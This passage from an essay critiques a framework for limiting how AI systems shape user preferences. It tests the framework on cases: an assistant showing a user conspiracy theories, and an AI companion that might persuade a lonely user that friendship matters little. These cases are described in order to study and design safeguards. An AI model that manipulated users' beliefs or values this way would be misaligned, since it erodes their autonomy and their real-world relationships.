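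Under the epistemic integrity constraint, a system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences. This would help Bob, whose assistant showed him conspiracy theories, but not the savings user. Whether it would help Leila depends on how good the AI's support is. Her belief that it will make her feel supported may well be accurate. The effect on her friendships is a separate matter, and none of these studies measured it.

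Inner coherence, which limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values, could even make matters worse. If Joan still thinks of herself as a loyal friend but tells her problems only to an AI, that conflict is a warning sign. The system can reduce it by encouraging her to ring her friends, or by persuading her that friendship doesn't matter much. Christman objected to theories that define autonomy as this kind of integration, because manipulation can produce a perfectly coherent set of desires. Bounded influence would discourage the system from changing how much Joan values friendship, but only if the designer has set the budget low enough.

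Kanwal and Tran describe the framework as a starting point. They leave others to settle the budget, the maximum gap, the baseline and the measure of distance between preferences, and they haven't tested the framework on anyone. They also admit that endorsement depends on when the person is asked. If Joan approves on day 28 but is lonely and regretful by day 90, the system passes on the first date and fails on the second. Asking over a longer period would catch approval that fades, but not approval produced by a lasting change in her preferences.

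The remaining constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, depends least on choosing between selves. A system that is unsure what someone wants should keep her options open. For an AI companion, that could mean encouraging users to stay in touch with people who can support them, as Shi and colleagues also suggest. Joan would then still have friends to return to if she changed her mind again. In the savings case, the assistant could send the user a plain monthly summary and let her take back control at any time. The constraint's weakness is that it relaxes as the system becomes more confident about what the person wants, so an assistant that had given her a strong and stable new preference would have less reason to keep the old option open.
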